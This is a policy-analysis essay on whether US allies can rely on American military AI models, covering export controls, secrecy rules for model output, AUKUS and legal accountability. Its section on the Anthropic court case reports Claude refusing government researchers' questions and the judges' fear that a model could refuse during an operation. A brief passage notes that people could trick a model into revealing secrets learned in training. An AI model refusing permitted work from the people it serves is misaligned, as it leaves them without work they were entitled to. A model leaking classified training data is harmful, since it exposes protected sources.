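NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. An official told Politico beforehand that the closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they have no consensus, and she expected them to discuss access informally. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, was not sending anybody.

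Jeanne Shaheen, an American senator, planned to attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI models, but a senator cannot stop the Commerce Department from sending a letter that restricts access. The leaders also pledged to make their AI models interoperable. That would help allied systems connect, but an American licence decision could still leave some of them without a model.

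### Precedents from outside AI

Ukraine offers the most worrying precedent. After Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, the United States halted arms deliveries to Ukraine. On 5 March CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that Washington had paused intelligence sharing too. Maxar, an American satellite company, blocked Ukrainian users from images they had been receiving through a US government programme. Washington resumed intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

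The pause was shorter than the June cut-off, but its purpose was worse for allies. In June, Lutnick was worried about a security flaw, and the allies were caught up in a ban aimed mainly at adversaries. In March 2025, Washington withheld help from a country at war in order to change its policy, and the policy changed within days. Ukraine has no defence treaty with the United States, so NATO members can reasonably expect better treatment. They cannot expect complete immunity, because the United States has penalised treaty allies as well:

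- In 1975 Congress stopped arms sales to Turkey after it invaded Cyprus, and did not lift the embargo until 1978.
- In 1985, after New Zealand turned away an American warship under its anti-nuclear policy, Washington cut back the intelligence it sent there. New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes.
- In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying a Russian air defence system.

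Over the same decades, though, American supply to allies was mostly steady. Belgium and the Netherlands assembled F-16 fighters under licence, Japan built F-15s, and Britain's nuclear deterrent depends on American Trident missiles. Grimm takes Trident as a model for AI, since Britain has full control of its weapons but relies on the United States to maintain them. The example is encouraging because the arrangement has outlasted several serious disagreements between the two governments.

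The comparison is limited because these allies physically held the weapons they had bought. Turkey kept flying its American aircraft during the embargo, though it ran short of spare parts. An air force in that position has months or years to find parts elsewhere or settle the dispute. Users of a hosted model would have no such time if access were cut off, so the long record of licensed weapons is reassuring mainly about AI that an ally runs on its own machines.

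Purchases by NATO and its members since June also slightly strengthen the case for relying on Washington. The Commerce Department let OpenAI's work with NCIA and Poland's purchase of Maven go ahead, and every such sale gives an American company a reason to lobby against the next cut-off. But the contracts are weak evidence that the allies feel safe relying on Washington, because buyers with no good alternative will buy even from a supplier they distrust.

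### Why the next cut-off might last longer

The June controls ended quickly partly because they hurt Americans. More than 80 cyber security leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter against them. Members of Congress questioned the new use of export law in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Anthropic, which had just filed to go public, sent executives to Washington within days. People close to the dispute told reporters that Trump would rather lift the ban worldwide than exempt a single country, and the ban was lifted worldwide.

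A ban that spared American users would face far less opposition in Washington. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in June, but it may be able to next time, and some companies are already learning to separate their users. JPMorgan Chase cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, according to heise online. The result might resemble what happened after the second letter, when the Americans on the list had Mythos 5 back while every ally waited.

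Better checks could help allies too by removing the technical excuse for cutting them off. An American official would then have to decide openly whether Denmark, for example, was a trusted partner.

### How fast each form of access could go

The table assumes that Washington has decided to cut off one ally and that the American companies obey.

| What the ally has | What Washington would have to do | When the ally would lose it | What it would have left |
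|---|---|---|---|
| A model on an American company's servers | Send the company a letter | Within hours, as in June | Older models that the letter leaves out, and other suppliers' models |
| An isolated installation on the ally's soil | Stop updates, repairs and the supplier's staff | Gradually, over months, if the ally can run it alone | The installed version, getting older |
| Downloaded open weights | Stop the publication of future versions | Never | The model, with the right to go on adapting it where its licence allows |

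Only the first row is based on experience. For the second, the public evidence is mostly statements by suppliers, such as Anthropic telling an American court that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is on a classified network. That is believable, but an isolated system can depend on its supplier in less obvious ways. Its software may need a new licence key every year. Its operators may be the supplier's engineers, which is how Germany's Vice Admiral Daum described Palantir's role at NATO. If an American order made those engineers leave, even a system with no outside connection could be in trouble within days.

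An ally could cheaply test whether it can keep the installation working without the supplier by disconnecting it for a month, sending the supplier's staff home, and having its own people run and repair it. There seems to be no public account of any ally having done so.

The isolated copy's main weakness is that it will become outdated. In June Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, expected open models to match its abilities in a few months at most. On either estimate, a copy of the best model of June 2026 would be ordinary by the summer of 2027. That matters most in cyber defence, where attackers will have newer models.

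Grimm proposes isolated computing clusters in each European country, which would run the same models as the American government and receive new versions a few weeks after release. This would improve on hosted access, because an ally that was cut off would keep the models it already had and lose only new versions. But each delivery would be an export of weights, so Washington would have a chance to refuse every few months. Although a sudden cut-off would be unlikely, Washington could fairly easily reduce access gradually by withholding new versions.

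### What would settle the question

The best evidence that Washington will keep access open would be a published guarantee. To be worth much, it would have to name the allied bodies it covers, exempt them in advance from any licence requirement on models they already use, and promise notice, say six months, before withdrawal. The list attached to Lutnick's second letter shows that a suitable format already exists, and he could have added allied defence ministries to it. The guarantee could also go in June's executive order, which already gives officials a part in choosing trusted partners. The national security memorandum NSPM-11 protects American agencies from suppliers who might disable their systems, but allies have no equivalent protection.

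Even a written promise might not survive a quarrel, because an administration can withdraw it. An exemption in an act of Congress would be harder to undo. Congress could also hurt allies, because the bill on remote access would give the Commerce Department clear authority for what it did in June. A court ruling that hosted use is not an export would help allies in the meantime.

Without a guarantee, allies will learn most from the next crisis. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, predicted in the House of Lords that there would be one. If Washington again restricts a model because of a security flaw but leaves allied ministries connected, that would suggest the June restriction was largely a government's clumsy first use of a new power. Withdrawing a model from one ally during a dispute over something else, such as trade or a military operation that the ally had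 declined to join, would be a much more serious sign. Washington has withdrawn intelligence from Ukraine in this way, but it has not yet done the same to any ally with AI.

Until then, an ally can reasonably assume that American models will be available nearly all the time, with unannounced interruptions of a few weeks. It can rent them for work that can wait a few weeks, but needs a model on its own computers for the rest.

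## Whether AI and its output can be shared across secrecy rules

An ally with steady access to American models would still face American secrecy rules. A military model is most useful when it can read classified reports, and the rules on who may see those reports also apply to the answers it writes from them.

An Australian major on loan to an American headquarters in Hawaii might sit beside an American captain who asks a model on SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, which ports an opposing fleet could use next month. Even if the major has Australia's highest clearance and is working on the same plan, she probably cannot ask the model herself, and the captain may not be allowed to show her the answer.

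### Who may log in

The companies that run AI on SIPRNet have contracts to serve the Pentagon's users, so the major needs an American account. A commander can request one for her, but many military networks rely on guarding their boundary. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) calls this network-centric security and contrasts it with data-centric security, in which each file carries its own protection and the system checks every request to open it. On a network with the older kind of security, staff would have to find and restrict everything a foreign officer may not see before letting her in, so it is much easier to refuse her.

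Export law could also restrict sharing. Under the June controls, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the major use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even in Hawaii.

The captain can get round all this by asking the question for her, but the answer may draw on reports she isn't allowed to see.

### Which documents the model may read

A model on a secret network usually has not been trained on the secrets it is asked about. Instead, it relies on a process called retrieval. When a US captain asks a question, a search program picks, say, 20 reports that seem relevant from a database and copies them into the model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes its answer from those reports. A well-designed search uses the permissions of the person asking, so the captain's 20 reports can include some marked NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals").

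Byman (2025) argues in an essay that the American system for releasing intelligence puts security ahead of sharing and often defaults to NOFORN, even when a report reveals no highly sensitive source or method. Analysts have an incentive to mark reports too strictly because they are rarely criticized for it, whereas marking one too loosely could end their careers.

Material from allies comes with its own limits on sharing. If an AI system's search retrieves a report that Britain gave only to the United States, the Americans need British permission before they show the report, or an answer based on it, to an Australian. Britain would very likely agree.

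### What marking the answer takes

*Identification and Markings*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires anyone who writes a new document from classified ones to carry forward the sources' markings, mark each paragraph separately, list the sources and give the whole document the highest level of any part. If a summary of 19 Confidential reports includes one fact from a Secret report, the whole summary is Secret, though a reader can still extract the Confidential paragraphs.

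These rules are hard to apply to a model's answer, because nobody can be sure which of the 20 reports a given sentence came from. The model can list its sources, but it may list the wrong ones or use a fact from a report it does not cite.

The closest rule covers "dynamic" documents, such as database search results. If the system can work out the correct marking, it must display it. If not, the result should take the highest level in the whole database and carry a warning, and nobody may use it as the basis for marking another document. In that case, a model's answer about the depth of a harbour, taken from a public chart, would be marked Secret if that was the highest level in the database.

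That rule is about classification levels and does not mention NOFORN. A cautious security officer would probably treat release markings the same way, and the captain could not then show the major anything until someone had checked the original reports.

In March 2026, the Information Security Oversight Office, which sets the US government's standards for marking classified information, published a notice on AI (ISOO, 2026). The office told agencies that the existing rules apply and barred staff from entering classified material into AI systems connected to the internet or to unapproved networks, but it did not explain how to mark AI output. American intelligence agencies have standards for citing AI-generated reporting, according to Federal News Network. A reader may therefore learn that a model was involved, which helps in judging the text but does not determine who may read it.

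### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the captain's answer draws on 20 reports and that each is releasable to Australia with probability 0.9, independently of the others. One unreleasable report blocks the answer. The major may therefore read 90 per cent of the reports but only about 12 per cent of the answers that draw on 20 of them (0.9 to the 20th power). With five reports per answer, the share rises to about 59 per cent (0.9 to the 5th power).

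The table shows how often the whole answer is releasable under other assumptions.

| Reports used | 95% of reports releasable | 90% releasable | 70% releasable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | Under 0.1% |

The right-hand column might describe a large coalition, since fewer reports are releasable to 30 countries than to one. The table suggests that the problem will grow as models improve, because better models can read more reports. On these assumptions, an agent that read 200 reports would almost never produce a releasable answer.

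In practice, release decisions are correlated, because reports from the same satellite or agent tend to carry the same marking. If all 20 reports always passed or failed together, the answer would be releasable 90 per cent of the time. The figure for a real headquarters is probably well above 12 per cent and well below 90, but there seems to be no published measurement.

The system could instead check the reader's nationality before it searches. When the major asked a question, it would search only the reports releasable to Australia, and she could read whatever the model wrote from them, provided the labels were right. On the same assumptions, she would get an answer every time, based on an average of 18 reports instead of 20.

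She would be missing at least one relevant report in 88 per cent of cases. If only one report contained the fact that mattered, she would miss it one time in ten. If the answer depended on three reports, she would lack at least one of them 27 per cent of the time. The missing reports are also likely to be better than average, because officials have the most reason to withhold those from their best sources.

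She might not notice the gap, since a model writes just as fluently from 18 reports as from 20. The system could show her a notice that it had left out two reports, but sometimes even a report's existence is secret. She and the captain could then plan from different answers to the same question while believing the answers were the same.

It would be safer for both of them to use the filtered answer for joint work. The captain could then read the two NOFORN reports separately and, if either changed the conclusion, ask for permission to release the fact that changed it. This is slower than letting the model read everything, but the officials who decide on release would only have to review one sentence instead of a whole answer.

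### Weights trained on American secrets

The model in the example reads classified data but is not trained on it. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on such data. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, according to The Decoder. Company employees would need a security clearance to see any of the data. The Pentagon planned to test the models on unclassified data first.

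Training changes a model's weights. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original MIT Technology Review story, which warned that surveillance reports and battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves".

If some of a model's training data were NOFORN, the United States would almost certainly refuse at first to give the weights to Australia. No public rule covers this case, but American officials treat what someone derives from a secret as secret unless they have grounds to decide otherwise. Such grounds are hard to find for model weights, because nobody can reliably find and remove what a model learned from one document the way an editor can cut a NOFORN paragraph out of a report.

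Testing would not settle the matter either. *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a study from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, points out that a model may base its answers on sensitive training data without reciting them. A model that refused to repeat an intercepted message could still give correct answers that it had learned only from that message.

The Wharton study treats people tricking a model into revealing secrets as a smaller concern on the Pentagon's own networks, where firewalls already restrict access to cleared staff. This would not hold for a copy in another country, where local engineers could question it for months with no American watching. Even inside the American forces, people have different clearances, and daily.dev's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, a summary of the same MIT Technology Review article,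 notes that leaks between departments are harder to control than leaks to the internet.

The Americans could avoid much of this by keeping secrets out of any weights they might want to share. They could give an ally the ordinary commercial model and have the model retrieve reports that both countries may see. They could also train a second version on releasable data alone. Engineers can store the changes from training in a small separate file, so an American version and a Five Eyes version could use the same underlying model. The second version might be less accurate because it was trained on less data, and the model's developer and the Commerce Department would still have to approve sharing the underlying model.

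If the Pentagon trains its own versions without such a plan, the gap inside a shared headquarters will widen. The captain and the major might start with the same commercial product, but only the captain's version would be trained on data from American operations.

### Data labels

Filtering files by nationality requires a machine-readable label on each one. NATO has standards for such labels, and its version of Maven uses them to enforce the conditions that member states attach to their data. But DoD OIG found in July 2025 that neither the Pentagon's chief information officer nor its AI office had set a standard for labelling information on the networks the department shares with allies. Someone writing a report for only some allies has to know which label will keep it from the others. Officials agreed to write a standard, and the auditors kept their recommendation open until they could confirm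 that it existed.

The labels also have to be accurate. If half the NOFORN markings in the calculation above were unnecessary and officials removed them, 95 per cent of reports would be releasable instead of 90. The chance of being able to release an answer based on 20 reports would then rise from 12 to 36 per cent. Correcting old markings might help allies more than a better model would.

### Coalition networks

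The older remedy is a separate network that holds only what everyone on it may see. The Pentagon calls this a Mission Partner Environment. Several countries' forces use it to plan and carry out operations together, at a single security level and in a common language, with information classified up to Secret. If the headquarters in Hawaii put a model on such a network, the major could log in, and every member could see the answer because the model would have access only to shared documents. But someone would first have to release those documents and copy them to the network.

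NATO's Federated Mission Networking lets each country connect its own network to the others for an operation, rather than having them all use one network. The alliance publishes common standards and interfaces for this in successive versions called spirals. NATO developed the idea from the network that coalition forces shared in Afghanistan. The Pentagon's plan for sharing information aims in part to match the NATO specifications.

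So far the United States has many coalition networks that are not connected to one another. The Defense Department's inspector general found that the department was still sharing classified information through multiple bilateral networks, although the department's strategy calls for each partner's command system to be open to every other approved partner. Central Command and Indo-Pacific Command were each building an interface to link the networks in their own regions. The Air Force was developing a system called SABRE for the whole department, with chat, email, file sharing and video calls.

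This patchwork would require somebody to install, approve and update a model on each network. A model on a network shared with Japan could not use reports stored on a network shared with Australia.

The inspector general attributes the delay mostly to rules. The technology for protecting individual files had outpaced American policy, and using it to share secrets with foreigners may not comply with the current rules. The Pentagon also had no standard method for judging whether such a network was safe until March 2025, when it approved one on condition that officials review it after six months.

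Nobody had clearly defined what SABRE must be able to do to count as finished. The auditors watched it in Project Olympus, a coalition demonstration in 2024, but could not determine how far it would meet the Pentagon's goals, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the system is ready for allies.

Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026) reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, said outdated policies limit the sharing of classified information and hold back AI. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look weak, but the complaint is consistent with what the American auditors found.

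### Writing for release

Analysts can also write for allies from the start. American intelligence agencies have long used the "tearline", a line in a report below which the author puts a version that partners may have, without the details that would reveal a source. A language model can draft this version in seconds, but it should work only from releasable reports. A model that has also read NOFORN reports may include a date or a place that appears only in them.

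A foreign disclosure officer, the official who decides what allies may see, still has to approve the text. Suppose a headquarters produced 1,000 answers a day for allied officers. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Few headquarters could spare that many people, so officials would have to approve whole categories in advance. For example, they might let the Five Eyes see any ship position from a particular sensor once it is a day old.

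The Pentagon already does something like this when it sells weapons. *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes "anticipatory policies", in which officials decide how they will review a technology for a group of countries before any of them asks for it.

### What auditors found about release decisions

Officials use the system that GAO examined to decide whether a foreign partner may have sensitive military technology or classified information. An ally that wanted a model fine-tuned on American secrets would probably need approval for both. About 7,000 foreign sales a year go through the process, and no single office is in charge of it. Each service has its own database of past decisions, so an army official who needs to know the navy's policy may have to ask a navy colleague.

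Six of the ten organisations that the Pentagon surveyed had missed deadlines, and some blamed a lack of staff. The navy alone estimated it was short of 126 full-time staff. Some disclosure officers in the field serve for as little as six months and often move on just as they become proficient.

Officials told GAO that the process generally works well, and it probably does for familiar equipment. One of them estimated that more than 70 per cent of cases continue an earlier sale, such as an update to equipment the partner already has. Early delays affect fewer than a tenth of requests, usually those involving new technology. An ally's first request for a frontier model on secret data would be new in almost every respect. GAO's examples of technologies with their own specialised reviews include stealth, night vision and satellite navigation, but not AI.

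The review can go much faster when Washington wants it to. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, officials finished some reviews within hours, and others that normally take a year within weeks, by working overtime and setting aside other countries' cases. This suggests much of the delay comes from staffing and priorities, which a president could change for close allies. The Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms by May 2026 and expected to finish the rest by November, though GAO's account of this progress relies largely on the officials responsible for the reforms.

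Allies can be excluded when a release decision comes too late, as has happened in space operations. Many countries that had previously joined Space Flag, an American exercise in fighting under attack in space, could not take part in 2025 because the organisers had based it on an operational plan that they could not release to foreigners, according to Defense One (2025). Even Australian officials told GAO they were concerned. Defense Daily's *Classification Remains Barrier to DoD Space Information Sharing with Allies* quotes GAO as finding that the Pentagon has "grappled for years" with overclassification and information sharing in combined space operations.

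The evidence from Space Flag is discouraging for AI because the planners' task was much easier than clearing AI output would be. The exercise recurs, and they knew in advance which countries usually attend. If they could not produce a releasable plan in the time they had, they are unlikely to clear thousands of machine-written answers a day without new rules.

The Department of War's inspector general has also examined how Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for any war with China, shares intelligence with its coalition partners. The resulting report, *Evaluation of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026), is classified in full. The public record shows only that it makes six recommendations, all of which remain open. The auditors evidently found problems, but outsiders cannot tell how serious they were.

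### AUKUS and the licence exemptions

Through AUKUS, Australia and Britain have won a concession on export rules for military technology. The pact is best known for its plan to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, but its Pillar II covers advanced technology, including AI.

In April 2023 the three countries used AI on a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles to detect and track military targets at Upavon in southern England. They retrained the models during the flights and exchanged them with one another. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced common algorithms for the P-8A patrol aircraft, which would process data from all three countries' sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines.

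These trials are the best public evidence that allies can share the models themselves as well as their output. But the trials involved specialised models for recognising objects and sounds, which the partners had developed for joint use. A commercial frontier model belongs to a company, and one fine-tuned on NOFORN reports would raise all the difficulties described above.

CSIS's *The AUKUS Inflection* concluded that by mid-2025 Pillar II had produced successful experiments but no new capability for all three forces. It partly blames the governments for focusing on linking their defence industries instead of choosing specific projects.

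Since 1 September 2024, an exemption in the State Department's arms export rules has allowed approved companies and government bodies in the United States, Britain and Australia to exchange most defence technology without a separate licence for each transfer. Britain and Australia changed their own rules to match. This can save months of paperwork for a British company that adjusts drone software with an American partner.

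The exemption covers only users whom the governments have approved, and the State Department keeps a list of technologies that still need a licence. Sharing secrets also requires a decision to disclose them, so a NOFORN report stays NOFORN even if the two companies can trade freely. The exemption does not cover the Commerce Department's controls, so it would not have kept Fable available in London in June.

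Small companies also worry about being punished for mistakes. Sofi, who proposed opening American supercomputers to the AUKUS partners, reports that harsh penalties for minor mistakes could outweigh the benefits of working with Americans. A start-up may reasonably decide that sending one file to the wrong address is a greater danger than losing a defence contract.

Canada does not belong to AUKUS, but it has had its own exemption from American arms licensing for decades, and Canadian and American defence companies work closely together. The exemption is generally limited to unclassified items, so it could help a Canadian company exchange ordinary military software but would almost certainly not cover a model trained on American secrets. New Zealand has no comparable exemption. Both countries have formally expressed interest in joining parts of Pillar II, as have Japan and South Korea, but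 CSIS found that the AUKUS governments had not made clear what a new member would have to do.

### Security clearances

Researchers need approval, as does the technology they share. According to Sofi, the United States and Australia do not automatically recognise each other's security clearances, so every researcher on a joint project must be vetted twice. He adds that the checks take longer for people with family or educational ties to countries of concern. This group probably includes many AI researchers, because the field recruits internationally.

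Governments have ways round this for individuals. A government can vouch for an officer's clearance when she visits or joins another country's headquarters, which is how foreign officers come to work there. NATO has a more general arrangement for its own secrets, in which each member vets its own citizens and the others accept the result. The Five Eyes have also coordinated classified research for decades through the Technical Cooperation Program, a forum for their defence scientists. The obstacle therefore delays people more than it excludes them, and it matters most for engineers who move between short projects.

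Full recognition between Washington and Canberra would let the major in Hawaii start work sooner and get an account more easily, but she still could not read a NOFORN report.

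## Whether allies can answer for decisions made with American models

Suppose the Americans have cleared a British brigadier in a coalition headquarters to see a model's ranked list of possible targets. If she approves a strike, she answers for it under British law. But the Pentagon and the model's maker agreed on what the model may do, and Americans tested it. She had no say in either, and she may never see the test results.

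### What the American contracts permit

Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause so that suppliers' own policies would not affect military decisions. In a Department of War memo of 9 January, he gave officials 180 days to put the clause into every contract for AI services.

"Lawful" in these contracts means lawful for American forces, and allies have accepted some limits that the United States has not. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have all joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. When Maven proposes weapons for a strike, it could include cluster munitions, which a British officer may not use. The treaty lets its members fight beside forces that have these weapons, provided that they don't use them or ask for them when the choice of weapon is theirs. The officer may therefore stay in the headquarters, but she has to notice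 the suggestion and reject it.

Anthropic would not accept the clause unless the contract ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted on allowing any use that the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). On 3 March, four days after announcing the decision publicly, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries.

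Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the company's products were no meaningful threat and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

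The appeals judges relied partly on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had objected to an operation the Pentagon was considering because it would breach the company's terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. But the court found it enough that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

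Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces is not the sort of danger the law was written for (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

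The ruling affects allies because a model's maker is one of the few outsiders who might object to a use that an allied government would also oppose. Seventeen former American security officials told the court that no company can keep its safety promises "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Still, allied ministries may sympathize somewhat with Hegseth, since few of them would want a company in San Francisco to decide, in the middle of a war, which of their operations were acceptable.

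OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and published the limits it had obtained alongside it. Its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, or take over other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

These limits depend on the rules they refer to, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes will not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The passage on testing cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date, but the sentence on human control mentions department policy without a date.

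OpenAI's technical arrangement is a firmer limit. The Pentagon can use the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a copy on the weapon itself. That is a good argument about drones, but the arrangement does not prevent a model in a data centre from ranking targets for people to approve, which is the use an allied officer is most likely to encounter.

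OpenAI's right to end the contract may not help either. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that under NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, a company needs the government's approval to withdraw a model, even on safety grounds. An ally should therefore not count on the supplier to stop a use that the ally considers unlawful.

### Which citizens the limits protect

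Two days after announcing its agreement, OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance. The Pentagon may not intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including by buying personal data from commercial brokers. In American surveillance law, a US person is, broadly, a citizen or permanent resident, which a Canadian in Toronto is not. NSPM-11 similarly restricts unlawful surveillance "against the American people".

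For everybody else, the published contract requires the Pentagon to follow existing American law and to have a defined foreign intelligence purpose. That law protects foreigners abroad only weakly. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not cover a search of a foreigner's property in another country. In 2022 President Biden ordered American signals intelligence agencies to consider people's privacy regardless of nationality, but a later president can revoke the order.

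By long custom, the Five Eyes countries do not target one another's citizens, which gives those citizens some protection. Citizens cannot enforce the custom in court, however, and NATO has no equivalent. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had monitored the phone of Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor.

The OpenAI agreement has one more limit that helps allied citizens, at least for now. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, will not use OpenAI's services under this contract and would need a new one to do so. The exclusion covers only OpenAI, and the NSA has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The public cannot see what limits, if any, apply to that model's use on foreigners.

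Denmark could write protection for people in Denmark into its own contract with OpenAI, but the term would govern only what Danish officials did with the model. To restrain the Pentagon, Denmark would need a promise from Washington. It would have reason to ask for one, because European governments are responsible for the intelligence they share. In a 2021 case about British bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state passing intercepted material abroad must make sure the recipient can prevent its abuse. A government that sends intercepts to an American headquarters should therefore find out whether a model will process them and under which rules.

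### What binds an allied commander

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that users can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles are political commitments that no court enforces.

The United States also agreed to them, and they closely follow the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. But in the January memo, under a heading that dismissed "utopian idealism", Hegseth ordered his AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his new strategy. Washington and its allies may therefore still endorse the same six principles but interpret them differently.

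An essay on command responsibility on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, shows that rules on human control already differ in wording.

| Source | Wording | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | American forces |
| British military publication JSP 936, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | British forces |
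| British defence ministry's wider doctrine | "Meaningful human control", through involvement that suits the context | British forces |
| NATO principles | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Allied governments, as a political commitment |

A commander could arguably satisfy the American wording by deciding in advance where and when a weapon may operate. The British word "control" more naturally implies that somebody can still intervene after that. The British wording allows for context, so the difference may be small in practice, but a lawyer advising the brigadier would have to work from it.

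Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye has ratified the protocol, as have Australia and New Zealand. The Pentagon's lawyers review new weapons under the department's own rules. But Article 36 does not require a state to share its review, so a British lawyer may have to repeat the work without the American evidence.

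Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the AI-enabled kill chain, the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. If allied governments agreed, they would have to review a platform like Maven before using it for targeting, and decide when a new model inside it counts as a new weapon. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, that question could come up several times a year, and a six-month legal review would be out of date by the time it was finished.

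European members must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not bind the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. How far the convention applies in wartime is unsettled. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights held that it did not cover the victims of NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade. The court has since taken a broader view in a case about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

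The most useful precedent for AI concerns the duty to investigate. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in American aircraft to bomb two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths and had done so adequately. After a strike planned with an AI system, investigators would need to know which version of the model the staff used, what they asked it and which reports it drew on. If an American company or command holds those records, the ally might be unable to fulfil this duty. A ministry can solve this cheaply by making access to these records a condition of the contract.

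### The American rules are changing

In NSPM-11, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive on autonomous weapons. On 24 July, while the update was still pending, Just Security published a proposal to tighten the directive's definitions. As of early December, the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), from the Biden administration. Allies cannot tell whether an unpublished revision exists.

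The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Currently, people start an action and software assists them. The doctrine's new chapter on the future foresees systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it, and suggests that American forces may need completely autonomous systems. The drafters acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but do not supply them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

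The doctrine is not classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Allied staff who work with American commands may well have the new edition, though their parliaments and courts do not, which makes it harder for anyone at home to ask whether the two sets of rules are still compatible.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If passed, this would make the standard harder to drop, because the Pentagon can currently change the wording by itself.

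### AI in the Iran campaign

American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total for the first 13 days at about 6,000. Senior American officials said the software identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Washington Post reported that Claude, running inside Maven, ranked targets, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said people made the final decisions.

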